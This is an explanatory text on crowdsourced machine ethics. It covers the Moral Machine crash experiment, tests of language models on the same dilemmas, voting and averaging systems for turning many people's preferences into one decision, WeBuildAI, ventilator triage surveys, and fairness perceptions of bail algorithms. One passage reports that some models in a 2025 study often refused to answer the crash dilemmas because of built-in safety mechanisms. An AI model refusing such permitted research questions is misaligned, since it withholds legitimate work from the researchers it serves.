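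"The Moral Machine Experiment" (2018) defends its short list of features on practical grounds. Nine features were already far more than an ordinary survey can handle, because each added feature multiplies the number of cases. The site also let visitors design their own crashes, which might have shown which other features people cared about, but the paper doesn't analyse them.

The Moral Machine did not account for the visitor's own place in the crash. In the experiments reported in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, people who imagined themselves as the pedestrian were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined themselves as the passenger were the least willing. Larger numbers of pedestrians narrowed the gap but did not close it. The Moral Machine's weights may therefore be poor predictors of what people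 will accept from a car they are sitting in.

Another objection is that every visitor knew exactly who was in the car's path and that they would die. A real car might estimate a 60 per cent chance that a figure is a child and a 10 per cent chance that a collision would kill them. Someone could multiply the Moral Machine's weight for children by both probabilities, but no visitor judged a case that would test whether people agree with doing so. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a questionnaire study, argues that debates about such dilemmas create problematic expectations of self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues accept that the certainty was technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. They add that society should agree on a rule in advance, however rare such crashes turn out to be.

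### From preferences to policy

Even with perfect measurements of public preference, a government would still have to decide what to do with them. "The Moral Machine Experiment" (2018) is ambiguous on this point. It says that the public's preferences need not be the main arbiter of policy, but it also describes an opportunity to make machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has settled on them.

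Members of the team gave a more careful account in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*. They don't want anyone to turn the answers directly into policy or code. They regard online experiments as an addition to opinion polls and public comment periods, which have their own faults. Good polls are expensive to run at scale and often don't reveal people's reasons. Public comment periods mostly attract people who already follow the subject and can read technical regulations.

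They also suggest how policymakers might use the results. The German commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries, but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. The team finds these two positions hard to reconcile and says public preferences could serve as a tiebreaker when experts are divided like this. If experts reject a public preference, they at least know from the data which decision they will have to explain. The team also warns governments against borrowing a foreign code without asking their own citizens, and recommends surveying representative local samples.

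This is a sensible defence, but it gives the Moral Machine a smaller role than one might expect from the number of answers. To anticipate public anger, a government needs to know how people would react to an actual death. In the accepted manuscript of the 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues warned that preferences may change once real cars have killed identifiable people, but the published version omits this passage. If the public is to break a tie between experts, someone still has to decide whether to count its choices in the crashes or its views about what should matter, because the two conflict on social status.

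Other researchers have gone further than the team recommends. One group trained a voting system on the answers, and *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses them to simulate elections in which each of 137 countries is a single voter.

### Language models and the same crashes

Researchers now present written versions of the crashes to language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. In the example printed in *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests of how well models simulate human behaviour, each option describes what the car will do and then lists the dead, such as "1 woman, 1 boy, 1 girl". The comparison with people is slightly unfair because most visitors to the website looked only at the drawings, and those who opened the written description showed stronger preferences.

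In early trials for *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), some models often refused to answer because of their built-in safety mechanisms. The prompts printed in the paper also use a slightly different question from the one visitors answered. Models had to choose which approach is "more appropriate" for the vehicle, whether a human or a computer is driving.

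The largest recent comparison is by Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. He tested 75 models and model settings, most of them on 10,000 crashes each, and calculated nine AMCEs for every one. He then measured how far these were from the human averages:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²],

where each m is one of the model's weights and h is the corresponding human weight. If a model matched people on everything except age, where its weight was 0.89 instead of 0.49, D would be 0.40.

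Larger models were closer to people, but a tenfold increase in size reduced D by only about 21 per cent. Size explained about half of the variation between models. Models that work through a problem at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. Release date made no difference after Takemoto allowed for size, though nearly all the models dated from 2024 or 2025. He had to rely on outside estimates of size for the commercial models.

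Takemoto describes the trend as the emergence of more reliable moral judgment, but D measures only how closely a model agrees with the average visitor. Other things being equal, a model that gave no weight to social status would score worse than one that favoured executives over homeless people as much as visitors did. Yet on the sliders, visitors most often said that status should not count.

A model can also be close to the average human preference but apply it more consistently than people do. Larger models broadly share people's overall preferences but apply them almost without exception, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). If visitors spare the young 75 times in 100 and a model does so 98 times, both favour the young, but a car that followed the model would almost never make the opposite choice, which visitors made a quarter of the time.

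There is also no single public for the models to match. The MultiTP test gave 19 models the crash dilemmas in 107 languages and compared their answers with each country's preferences. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) reports that most of the models agreed only weakly with those preferences. Telling a model what kind of person to answer as may not fix this, because an assigned identity, particularly a political one, changes a model's choices substantially more than the same characteristic changes people's.

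## Voting with learned preferences: one decision from many people

The Moral Machine's weights describe what visitors favoured on average, but a car that is about to crash has to take one specific action. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a program that uses the site's data to choose that action. They argue that even ethicists can't agree on the correct principles for such cases, so a machine should follow what society would choose in a vote. The vote is a last resort for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle the matter.

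Because nobody can poll a million people in the second before a crash, Noothigattu and colleagues used statistical models to cast votes on people's behalf. Conitzer and colleagues had raised this idea in their 2017 proposal.

### How the system reaches a decision

Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors. They described each outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty of these count the victims of each character type, such as girls, executives and dogs, and another is the total number of victims. The last two indicate whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally. The researchers left out whether the car has to swerve, which had the smallest effect of the nine features the site varied.

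The program then fits a separate model to each visitor's answers. It assumes that the visitor gives every outcome a score, or *utility*:

utility = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃ + noise,

where each x is a feature of the outcome and each β is the visitor's weight for that feature. This is an additive model with a random amount added, which allows for people who answer similar questions differently. The visitor picks whichever outcome has the higher utility. If the two weighted sums are equal, each outcome has a 50 per cent chance. An outcome that is one point ahead has an 84 per cent chance, and one that is two points ahead has a 98 per cent chance. The program looks for the weights that make the visitor's actual answers most probable.

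The average visitor made only about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights, so very different sets of weights can fit the same answers equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues tested this with simulated voters whose true weights they knew. When each voter made 30 comparisons involving 10 features, a vote among the fitted models picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time. With 20 features, closer to the Moral Machine's 23, it did so 74.6 per cent of the time. They accept that 14 comparisons may be too few to model individuals accurately, but expect much of the noise in people's answers to cancel out across voters, although shared errors would remain.

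The next step is to average all the visitors' weights into one summary model, counting every visitor equally. When a dilemma arises, the car calculates the summary model's score for each option, leaving out the noise, and picks the highest-scoring option.

Noothigattu and colleagues show that this gives the same result as a vote, using a condition they call *swap-dominance*. Because the summary model includes noise, it can represent a large imaginary population whose members rank the options differently. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that puts A above B has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. If there is a third option, C, for example, at least as many people must hold the order A-B-C as B-A-C, and at least as many must hold A-C-B as B-C-A.

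If A swap-dominates B, a reasonable voting rule can elect B only in a tie with A. A rule is reasonable if, like most familiar voting rules, it treats all options alike and never penalizes an option for moving up in someone's ranking. In the summary model, the option with the highest score swap-dominates all the others, so the car can choose it without holding an election. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to other kinds of dominance, including one in which an option beats another if a majority prefers it, and finds that these different kinds select the same option.

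These results apply to the imaginary population, not to the 1.3 million visitors. Voting rules give different winners when people disagree in complicated ways, but averaging has already replaced the visitors' disagreements with random noise around a single set of weights, so the choice of voting rule no longer matters.

To find out how much the averaging affects the system's choices, Noothigattu and colleagues compared those choices in 3,000 dilemmas with an estimated vote among the individual models. They used the *Borda count*, in which a voter's last choice gets no points, the next one up gets one point, and so on. The two methods agreed in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. These figures don't measure agreement with actual people, because both methods start from the same fitted models. An error in fitting a visitor's weights would affect both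 methods, so the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

### What an average can hide

Suppose 60 people give a feature a weight of +1 and 40 people give it −2. The average is

(60 × 1 − 40 × 2) / 100 = −0.2.

If two options differ only in this feature, the averaged model will choose the one without it, even though 60 of the 100 people favour the one with it.

A vote among the individual models would narrowly go the other way. Each of the 60 has an 84 per cent chance of picking the option with the feature, and each of the 40 has a 2 per cent chance, so that option would get about 51 votes, compared with the 42 predicted by the averaged model. This dilemma would be among the 1.8 per cent in which the two methods disagree. Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data, probably because they require the smaller side to have much larger weights. They could still be concentrated on particular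 features, which an overall rate of agreement would not show.

The averages in conjoint experiments have a related problem. Political scientists use these experiments to study what voters want in a candidate, and often take a positive average marginal component effect (AMCE) to mean that most voters prefer the attribute. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that the AMCE can indicate the opposite of what most voters prefer, even if every respondent is rational.

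The crashes on the Moral Machine can illustrate how this happens. Suppose 60 of 100 visitors would spare the young if all else were equal, but care more about who is crossing legally. The other 40 always spare the old. In each crash, chance decides which of the two groups is crossing legally, so the 60 spare the young half the time. The young therefore survive in only 30 answers out of 100, which gives an AMCE of 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, even though most visitors would favour them if all else were equal.

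Nothing this extreme can have happened with the real figure for age, because in a balanced set of crashes an AMCE of 0.49 requires about half of the visitors to favour the young. The AMCE of 0.06 for staying on course is much weaker evidence, because it could arise if only 6 per cent of visitors preferred inaction and everyone else ignored that factor.

*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the AMCE as a meaningful summary of individual preferences because it gives the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected vote share, however much voters differ in what they want and how strongly they want it. Candidates in real elections almost never differ in only one respect, so it may not matter much which one a majority would choose if they did. The same is true of the options in a crash. But vote share is a less natural goal for a car than for a candidate. Even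 a slightly negative weight makes the car decide against a feature whenever the options are otherwise equal.

One could also argue that the 40 people in the first example should win because they care twice as much. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a suggestion by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a strong preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Under averaging, the 10 per cent would need weights more than six times as large. Baum points out that this approach requires a way to compare how strongly different people hold their views. The comparison is especially hard when people hold *protected values*, which they refuse to trade against anything else. Two people with opposed protected values would have infinite weights in opposite directions.

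People who care more may well deserve more influence, but Noothigattu and colleagues' weights probably don't measure how much people care. Their model has the same amount of noise for everybody, so a visitor gets a large weight for a feature if it reliably predicts their answers. Someone who mildly prefers to save women but always does so will get a larger weight than someone who cares a great deal, agonizes over each case and sometimes changes their mind. Averaging the weights therefore gives more influence to consistent people, who aren't necessarily the people who care most.

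### A minority that weighs features differently

The 40 people in the example prevailed because their weights were larger. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine what happens without that advantage. They model a population with a majority and a minority. Everyone within a group has the same weights, and every person's set of weights has the same overall size. Feffer and colleagues then ask how often the averaged weights produce the minority's choice when the two groups disagree.

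Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins less often than its share of the population would suggest. These figures follow from their formula:

| Minority's share of the population | Disputes it wins if the groups disagree on half of all pairs | Disputes it wins if they disagree on five-sixths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 6% |
| 40% | 37% | 26% |

Suppose the majority cares only about age and a 40 per cent minority cares only about legality. The averaged weights are 0.6 for age and 0.4 for legality, so the minority wins when the options differ a lot in legality and little in age. If the groups instead have nearly opposite weights for the same features, averaging cancels most of the minority's weights against the majority's, and the result mostly reflects the majority's preferences.

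Whether this amounts to tyranny is debatable. If the two groups voted on each dilemma, the majority would win every dispute, so the minority does better under averaging as long as people answer honestly.

They may have reason not to. In the example, members of the majority could pretend to want the car to spare people who cross illegally by reporting weights of 0.75 for age and −0.67 for legality. The average weight for legality would then be 0.6 × (−0.67) + 0.4 × 1, or about zero. The car would ignore legality, and the majority would win every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always find a report that cancels the minority's influence, whatever the minority reports. So if the groups' reports reach an equilibrium, where neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority gets its way in every case. When the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed,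 there is no equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues also argue, less formally, that people would not have to conspire, because they would only need to know the direction of the average and the relative size of the groups.

This probably did not distort the Moral Machine's data, since visitors had no reason to expect that a car would follow their answers. It is a more serious concern when people are told in advance how a system will use their answers. Even then, lying would be harder than in Feffer and colleagues' model, where people report their weights directly instead of answering comparisons.

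Other ways of combining weights have their own problems. A designer could take the median weight for each feature, which would be +1 in the 60-to-40 example. No individual can gain by lying under this rule, but in Feffer and colleagues' two-group model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. *Random dictatorship* instead picks one person by lot and applies that person's weights to everyone. The minority then prevails in proportion to its size, and nobody benefits from lying. But economists have called it unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula will be enough, and suggest that people with conflicting values also need a chance to argue with one another.

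### WeBuildAI: a vote among people with a stake

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried a smaller system with people its decisions would affect. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as pantries and shelters. On a busy day, a dispatcher had to find recipients for more than 100 donations, and often chose whichever was convenient. A fifth of the organizations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organization saves volunteers time, but it can favour wealthier areas because donors are often there.

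The study began with 23 participants (one of them a couple): the non-profit's staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organizations. Lee and colleagues decided which features could affect the vote. From the factors people had mentioned most in earlier interviews about what these groups considered fair, they chose those with reliable data. The final eight were travel time, the size of the recipient organization, income, poverty and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood, how recently and how often it had received donations, and whether the food was of a common type. They excluded an organization's type and address, which might hint at its clients' race, gender or age and lead to biased answers.

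Each participant spent an hour thinking aloud while choosing one recipient from each of 40 to 50 invented pairs. A program fitted the same kind of model that Noothigattu and colleagues had used to these choices. Participants could then build a second model by scoring the importance of each factor themselves, and 13 went on to answer another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the first. Finally, participants looked at example decisions from both models and chose the model that represented them better. The first model reflects inferred influence, and the second is closer to stated relevance. If the two conflicted, the participant decided which should count, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues used only visitors' choices.

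Lee and colleagues combined the models by voting rather than averaging. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. In their illustration, one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Option a gets 2 + 0 points, b gets 1 + 2 and c gets 0 + 1, so b wins. Every voter has the same number of points to give, so having larger weights in their model gives a participant no extra influence. With the 60-to-40 split and two options, the majority's choice would win. The result is only a recommendation to a dispatcher, who sees each leading candidate's score, average rank within each group of stakeholders and most notable features before deciding.

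In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants trusted it and considered it fair, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in how the non-profit's managers made decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, report that many participants answered up to 100 comparisons and that the resulting models predicted people's choices with about 90 per cent accuracy.

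The evidence on trust comes from a small group of volunteers, 15 of whom completed every individual session. People who spend several hours helping design an algorithm may be more inclined to trust it than people who are only subject to its decisions. Lee and colleagues also found that the way participants built their models may have influenced the beliefs they expressed. The people who eat the food had no vote because the non-profit had no contact details for them and the researchers thought they knew too little about the delivery process to judge its effects on everyone involved. Employees of the recipient organizations represented their interests instead.

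### Whose views, how measured and how combined

Leaving out the people who eat the food was a decision about *standing*, Baum's term for whose views count. Baum argues that anyone who bases a machine's ethics on public opinion must make three choices, about standing, measurement and aggregation, before the machine can learn anything. The designer can't leave these choices to a vote, because someone has to decide who votes. Baum gives the example of women in the United States, who first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

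Who has standing can change a decision even in ordinary driving. If a car learns from its passengers how fast to go, people outside who suffer from its pollution have no influence on its speed, and neither do future generations unless the designer finds someone to speak for them. Noothigattu and colleagues gave standing to the people who had visited a website.

Measurement concerns how the designer finds out what people think. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her answers about how she ought to drive will save energy, and either method could be said to find her real view. The Moral Machine's designers had the same problem when visitors' choices about social status conflicted with their slider settings.

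The third choice is how to combine the views. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish *social aggregation*, which combines the views of different people, from *moral aggregation*, which combines different values, as when one person balances age against legality. An averaged weight mixes the two. If a car using such weights makes a choice people find appalling, the weights alone don't show whether most visitors balanced the features badly or the averaging overrode most visitors' views.

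Seth Baum concludes that consulting the public reduces how far designers impose their own ethics but cannot stop them from doing so. The choice of features is another example. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that people may object to a car that considers gender or profession, and that their list omits probabilities and degrees of harm. Their voting procedure cannot add a missing feature, and a listed feature will affect decisions unless its average weight is exactly zero. A visitor who thinks a car should ignore gender can pull that average closer to zero but cannot vote to remove gender from the list.

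## Asking directly which facts may count: surveys on ventilators and bail

Researchers can give the public a say over the list of morally relevant features by asking which facts about a person should count. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) did this in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* During the COVID-19 pandemic, when British hospitals feared running out of ventilators, they ran two surveys that asked people to state which features were relevant.

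In June 2020, 525 UK residents read that some patients would die without a ventilator and that a doctor might have to choose who got one. They then typed five features of a patient that the doctor should consider and five that it would be morally wrong to consider, and explained each. An outside coder sorted the answers under headings, so a person who wanted children to come first and a person who wrote only "age" both counted as naming age. The percentages therefore measure how many people raised a subject, but not which patients they wanted to favour.

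Most people named age (81 per cent), general health (73 per cent) and the prospect of recovery (72 per cent) as things that should count. Fewer named dependents (36 per cent) or the severity of symptoms (31 per cent). People most often wanted doctors to ignore race (56 per cent), gender (45 per cent) and economic status (41 per cent), and 19 per cent wanted them to ignore age. Ten people refused to name anything that should count, five of them because they thought any such choice was unfair or discriminatory.

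In November and December, 505 other UK residents rated 30 features taken from these answers. Each item compared the patient with another who needed the same ventilator; for example, the patient was the older of the two. Respondents rated how much the feature should count, from strongly against the patient (−3) to strongly in the patient's favour (+3), with 0 meaning not at all.

### Agreeing that a fact counts, and agreeing which way

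People can agree that a fact should count and still disagree about whom it should help, so Chan and colleagues ran two tests on each feature. To test relevance, they recoded every non-zero rating as 1 and checked whether the average differed from 0.5, which shows whether clearly more or clearly fewer than half of the public would let the feature count. To test direction, they checked whether the average of the original ratings differed from zero. Because testing thirty features raises the risk of a false positive, they lowered the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. With 505 respondents, the relevance test is significant if the share of non-zero ratings is below about 43 per cent or above about 57 per cent.

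A feature can therefore pass both tests even though most people want doctors to ignore it. More than three-quarters of respondents gave being female a zero, clearly agreeing that it should not count. The others favoured women enough, on balance, to raise the average to +0.28, which is significantly different from zero.

Nine features passed both tests and had majority support. The highest averages were for patients who would die very soon without a ventilator (+2.02), were pregnant (+1.98), had waited a long time (+1.66) or were in extreme discomfort (+1.62). Healthcare workers who had caught COVID-19 from patients averaged +1.44, patients with a longer life expectancy +1.30 and those with several dependents +1.06. The lowest averages were for patients who had committed a violent crime (−0.65) or caught the virus through needless risks (−0.41).

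Averages near zero are harder to interpret. Obesity averaged +0.12, with half of respondents giving it zero, a quarter counting it in the patient's favour and a quarter against. Being a politician averaged +0.13, but more than three-quarters gave it zero. A lower expected quality of life averaged +0.03, although 59 per cent thought it should count one way or the other. If a designer used these averages as weights in an additive model, all three features would have almost no effect. Most respondents would agree with that for being a politician, but it would conflict with the majority view that quality of life should count.

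### What comes to mind

Only 3 per cent of people in the first survey named pregnancy as something that should count, but 86 per cent in the second counted it in the patient's favour. For waiting time, the figure rose from 5 per cent to 84 per cent. A designer who kept only the ten features that people named most often would have dropped pregnancy, which had the second-highest average of all 30.

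People may not have thought of pregnancy because most patients aren't pregnant. The instructions, however, gave age as an example, as those of the earlier kidney survey had. Age was mentioned most often, but Chan and colleagues warn that this shows only how readily it came to mind. The number of mentions is therefore a poor measure of importance.

Open answers can also be too vague to use. In the first survey, 24 people said a patient's criminal history should count and 28 said it should not. Chan and colleagues suspected that the two groups were thinking of different crimes, so in the second survey they asked about violent and non-violent crime separately. This time, 46 per cent counted violent crime against the patient, and 21 per cent counted serious but non-violent crime. Some of the disagreement in the first survey may have been about what "criminal history" meant.

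### Age as a proxy

Many people in the first survey named age as a proxy for medical considerations. Considerations such as life expectancy, prospect of recovery and quality of life made up 64 per cent of their explanations, and only 7 per cent appealed explicitly to anything non-medical, such as the patient's past contribution to society. General health was also partly a proxy, since 40 per cent of those asked about it cited a better chance of recovery.

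This matters in practice because a doctor who can estimate a patient's chance of recovery directly has less need to use age as a guide. The British Medical Association took a similar view in its guidance of April 2020. According to Chan and colleagues, it told doctors to consider chance of survival, prospect of recovery, other illnesses, frailty, the patient's wishes and whether the patient is an essential worker. It told them not to decide by age or disability, since a younger patient with other illnesses may be less likely to survive than an older one. Many of the people who named age may therefore have had the same aim as the association but a less accurate way of pursuing it.

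But people may also care about age itself. Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020), in *Which factors should be included in triage?*, tested this with 763 UK residents in May and June 2020. Respondents had to decide which of two patients would get the only ventilator, and could choose either patient or toss a coin. Even when the text said both patients had the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy, between 71 and 79 per cent chose the younger one, except when the patients were 72 and 71. The preference was stronger when the text said the older patient was less likely to survive.

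Age seems to be both a proxy for how long a patient has left to live and something people care about for itself. Some may think that everyone is entitled to a certain length of life, so a person of 55 has a stronger claim than a person of 82, who has already had it. However, the two patients were described as having equally long to live, which is hard to believe, so respondents may still have used age as a proxy. Wilkinson and colleagues suspected the same problem in a question about race, where some respondents may have assumed that survival rates differed even though the text ruled this out.

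### Rating one patient or choosing between two

The two teams' results are difficult to reconcile. In Chan and colleagues' second survey, being older counted slightly in a patient's favour on average, and only 21 per cent of respondents counted it against the patient. The surveys also gave opposite results on at least one other feature.

| Feature of the patient | Average rating, Chan and colleagues | Choices, Wilkinson and colleagues |
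|---|---|---|
| Older | +0.47 | 71–79% treated the younger patient |
| Frail | +0.41 | 60–69% treated the less frail patient |
| Needs the ventilator for a long time | +0.35 | 88–94% treated the patient who needed it for less time |
| Disabled | +0.44 | 74% treated a patient with no disability over one with a profound learning disability |

The choices in the table are between patients who differed clearly. When one patient was mildly frail and the other was not frail, 49 per cent of people chose to treat the one who was not. In three other comparisons involving disability, about as many people chose to toss a coin as to treat the less disabled patient.

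The results probably conflict partly because the surveys gave respondents different information. Wilkinson and colleagues told them that a patient who needed less time would free the ventilator for others, whereas Chan and colleagues told them only that the patient would need it for a particularly long time. The dates may also have mattered, since Chan and colleagues point out that much of the anxiety about overwhelmed hospitals had eased by November.

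The rating scale may have encouraged generous ratings. Of the 30 features, 25 had averages above zero, including being a celebrity. Being frail averaged +0.41, and being physically fit averaged +0.63. Although 43 per cent of respondents counted frailty in a patient's favour, only about 4 per cent counted fitness against one, so most of those who wanted to help the frail were evidently unwilling to mark down the fit. Respondents therefore don't appear to have split cleanly into one group that wanted to help the frail and another that wanted to help the fit. The scale let them give credit to both, whereas a doctor with one ventilator would have to choose. Chan and colleagues accept that people who favoured frail patients might still choose the less frail of two.

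The choices are better evidence of what people would want from a rule that has to decide between patients, at least about which way a feature should count. They also show that a feature sometimes counts only when the difference is large. When the patients were 72 and 71, 65 per cent of respondents tossed a coin. But because the patients usually differed in only one respect, the choices are weak evidence of how people weigh one feature against another. In one exception, respondents chose between a frailer patient of 66 and a less frail patient of 82, and 44 per cent treated the older patient while 31 per cent treated the younger.

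The surveys agree more closely on patients who care for others. In the rating survey, 57 per cent counted having several dependents in a patient's favour, and in the choice survey, 80 per cent chose to treat a parent of three young children over someone with no dependents. The British Medical Association's list does not include dependents. Its priority for essential workers covers all hospital staff, and 63 per cent of Wilkinson and colleagues' respondents likewise chose to treat a hospital worker over someone doing a non-essential job from home. But when Chan and colleagues asked about healthcare workers who did not treat COVID-19 patients, 53 per cent said the job should not count.

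The patient's chance of survival is central to the guidance, and people's ratings departed from the guidance here too. Only 51 per cent counted a low chance of survival against a patient, and 28 per cent counted it in the patient's favour, perhaps because they thought the worst-off should come first. When Wilkinson and colleagues asked people to choose between patients, large majorities chose to treat the one who was more likely to live, unless the chances were almost equal.

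Neither team thinks such majorities settle what hospitals should do. Chan and colleagues argue that a publicly funded health service should respond somewhat to the public's values, and that patients may lose trust in doctors whose rules differ greatly from their own. They also note that their respondents had no chance to hear arguments for and against a feature before rating it.

### Bail: which properties make a fact fair to use

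Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) focused on people's reasons in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, whereas in the ventilator surveys reasons were secondary to the features people named. They surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Judges in several American jurisdictions use it when deciding whether to release someone on bail. The sample included 196 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 380 from a panel chosen to resemble the census population.

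COMPAS relies on a long questionnaire. Respondents considered ten kinds of information from it, each with a sample question, and rated on a seven-point scale whether it was fair to use that information for bail. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 95 per cent thought it fair to use the current charges and 94 per cent the defendant's own criminal history. Majorities thought it unfair to use five others:

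- education and behaviour at school (71 per cent)
- quality of social life (70 per cent)
- the criminal history of family and friends (67 per cent)
- the safety of the neighbourhood (64 per cent)
- attitudes to crime, such as whether a hungry person has a right to steal (51 per cent).

They split almost evenly over personality, with 46 per cent calling it fair and 44 per cent unfair. The panel ranked the ten features similarly but agreed less about each.

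To explain these verdicts, the researchers listed eight properties that a feature might have, drawn from law, philosophy and social science. Courts, for example, require evidence to be relevant and reliable, and some philosophers hold that people should answer for their choices but not for circumstances they did not choose. In a pilot survey, respondents picked their reasons from this list. They cited relevance in 74 per cent of responses, and fewer than 3 per cent of respondents used the box for other reasons. The low use of the box is weak evidence that the list is complete, because people may settle for a listed reason instead of writing their own.

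The main survey used a better method. Respondents rated how far each feature had each property, separately from whether it was fair to use. The researchers then fitted a *logistic regression*, an additive model that predicts the odds of a verdict:

log(odds of "fair") = constant + b₁ × (reliability rating) + b₂ × (relevance rating) + … + b₈ × (group membership rating).

Each b becomes a multiplier on the odds for every extra point on the seven-point scale.

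| Property | What respondents rated | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The information is relevant to this decision | 2.47 |
| Causes the outcome | The feature can cause the defendant to breach bail | 1.29 |
| Reliability | The information can be assessed reliably | 1.27 |
| Control | A person can change the feature by choice | 1.18 |
| Group membership | Belonging to a legally protected group can cause the feature | 1.03 (not significant) |
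| Privacy | The information is private | 0.95 |
| Unequal effects | Using the information can harm protected groups | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Vicious cycle | Using the information can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |

If a respondent is equally likely to call a feature fair or unfair, one more point for relevance raises the probability of "fair" to 71 per cent (odds of 2.47 to 1), while one more point for control raises it to only 54 per cent.

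A model trained on half of the Mechanical Turk answers predicted the other half with 88 per cent accuracy, and the figure for the panel was 87 per cent. Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve, because nearly everyone approves of using the current charges. Without the property ratings, someone who always guessed the majority's verdict on each feature would be right about 72 per cent of the time. The ratings therefore add about 16 percentage points, a large improvement.

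The two properties most closely related to discrimination made no significant difference. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that people's objections go well beyond discrimination, the focus of most research on fair algorithms. But the survey's ten features did not include race or gender, so concerns about discrimination had less chance to show up.

### Disagreement about facts, or about fairness?

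One set of weights predicted most people's verdicts, yet respondents disagreed widely about which features had which properties. They disagreed most about cause and effect, such as whether belonging to a protected group can lead to a given feature. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in much the same way but start from different beliefs about the facts. If so, better data could settle some of the disputes, a possibility that asking only for verdicts would not have revealed. For example, two people who disagree about using the arrests of a defendant's friends might agree once they knew whether such arrests were related to breaching bail.

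This conclusion is attractive, but the model depends heavily on relevance, and "relevant for making this decision" may mean nearly the same as "fair to use". Someone who dislikes judging people by their friends may call the information irrelevant for that reason. The researchers checked whether asking about fairness changed the property ratings, and a separate group who were not asked about it gave very similar ratings. That rules out a large effect of the question, but the second group's own views on fairness could still have influenced their ratings.

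Albach (2021) addressed this problem in her thesis, *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, by surveying 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers. She repeated the bail survey and added decisions about child protection, hospital resources, insurance rates, loans and unemployment aid. For bail, the eight properties predicted verdicts with 82.6 per cent accuracy, against 90.5 per cent in the comparable analysis of the original answers. A model trained on one kind of decision predicted verdicts on another with about 80 per cent accuracy.

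Relevance alone usually predicted verdicts better than the other seven properties together, and often as well as all eight. The same was true of the original data. Albach therefore ran a further survey that replaced relevance with a more specific property, whether the feature makes the decision more accurate. In most cases, accuracy predicted verdicts almost as well. Accuracy is harder to dismiss as a synonym for fairness, and the result suggests that people mainly want to know whether information helps to get the answer right. One exception was women asked about insurance. Accuracy predicted their verdicts less well than relevance had, so "relevant" seems to have meant something beyond accuracy to them.

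A model fitted to everyone can also hide differences between individuals. *Explaining Models* (2019), a study of how explanations of an algorithm affect people's sense of its fairness, found from participants' comments that they differed in how much weight they gave to considerations such as relevance and control. This is consistent with the 2018 result, since a single set of weights can predict most yes-or-no verdicts even if people weigh each property somewhat differently. But people who agree on the facts might still disagree on close cases.

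One way to give people the same facts is to show them the data. Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning*, showed 90 crowdworkers graphs of how each predictor was related to reoffending among 6,172 defendants in Florida, then asked whether an algorithm should use that predictor. Some worked alone and others discussed the question in groups of three. The researchers concluded that people could use the graphs to make informed decisions, and found that members of more diverse groups were more likely to agree with the overall majority. But a later experiment with 80 people, reported in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021), found that the type of graph changed how fair people thought a predictor was.

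### The same order, but different limits

Most of this evidence comes from Americans. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) found that 23 of the 39 studies it covered took place only in the United States. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues expect the weights to depend on a society's norms.

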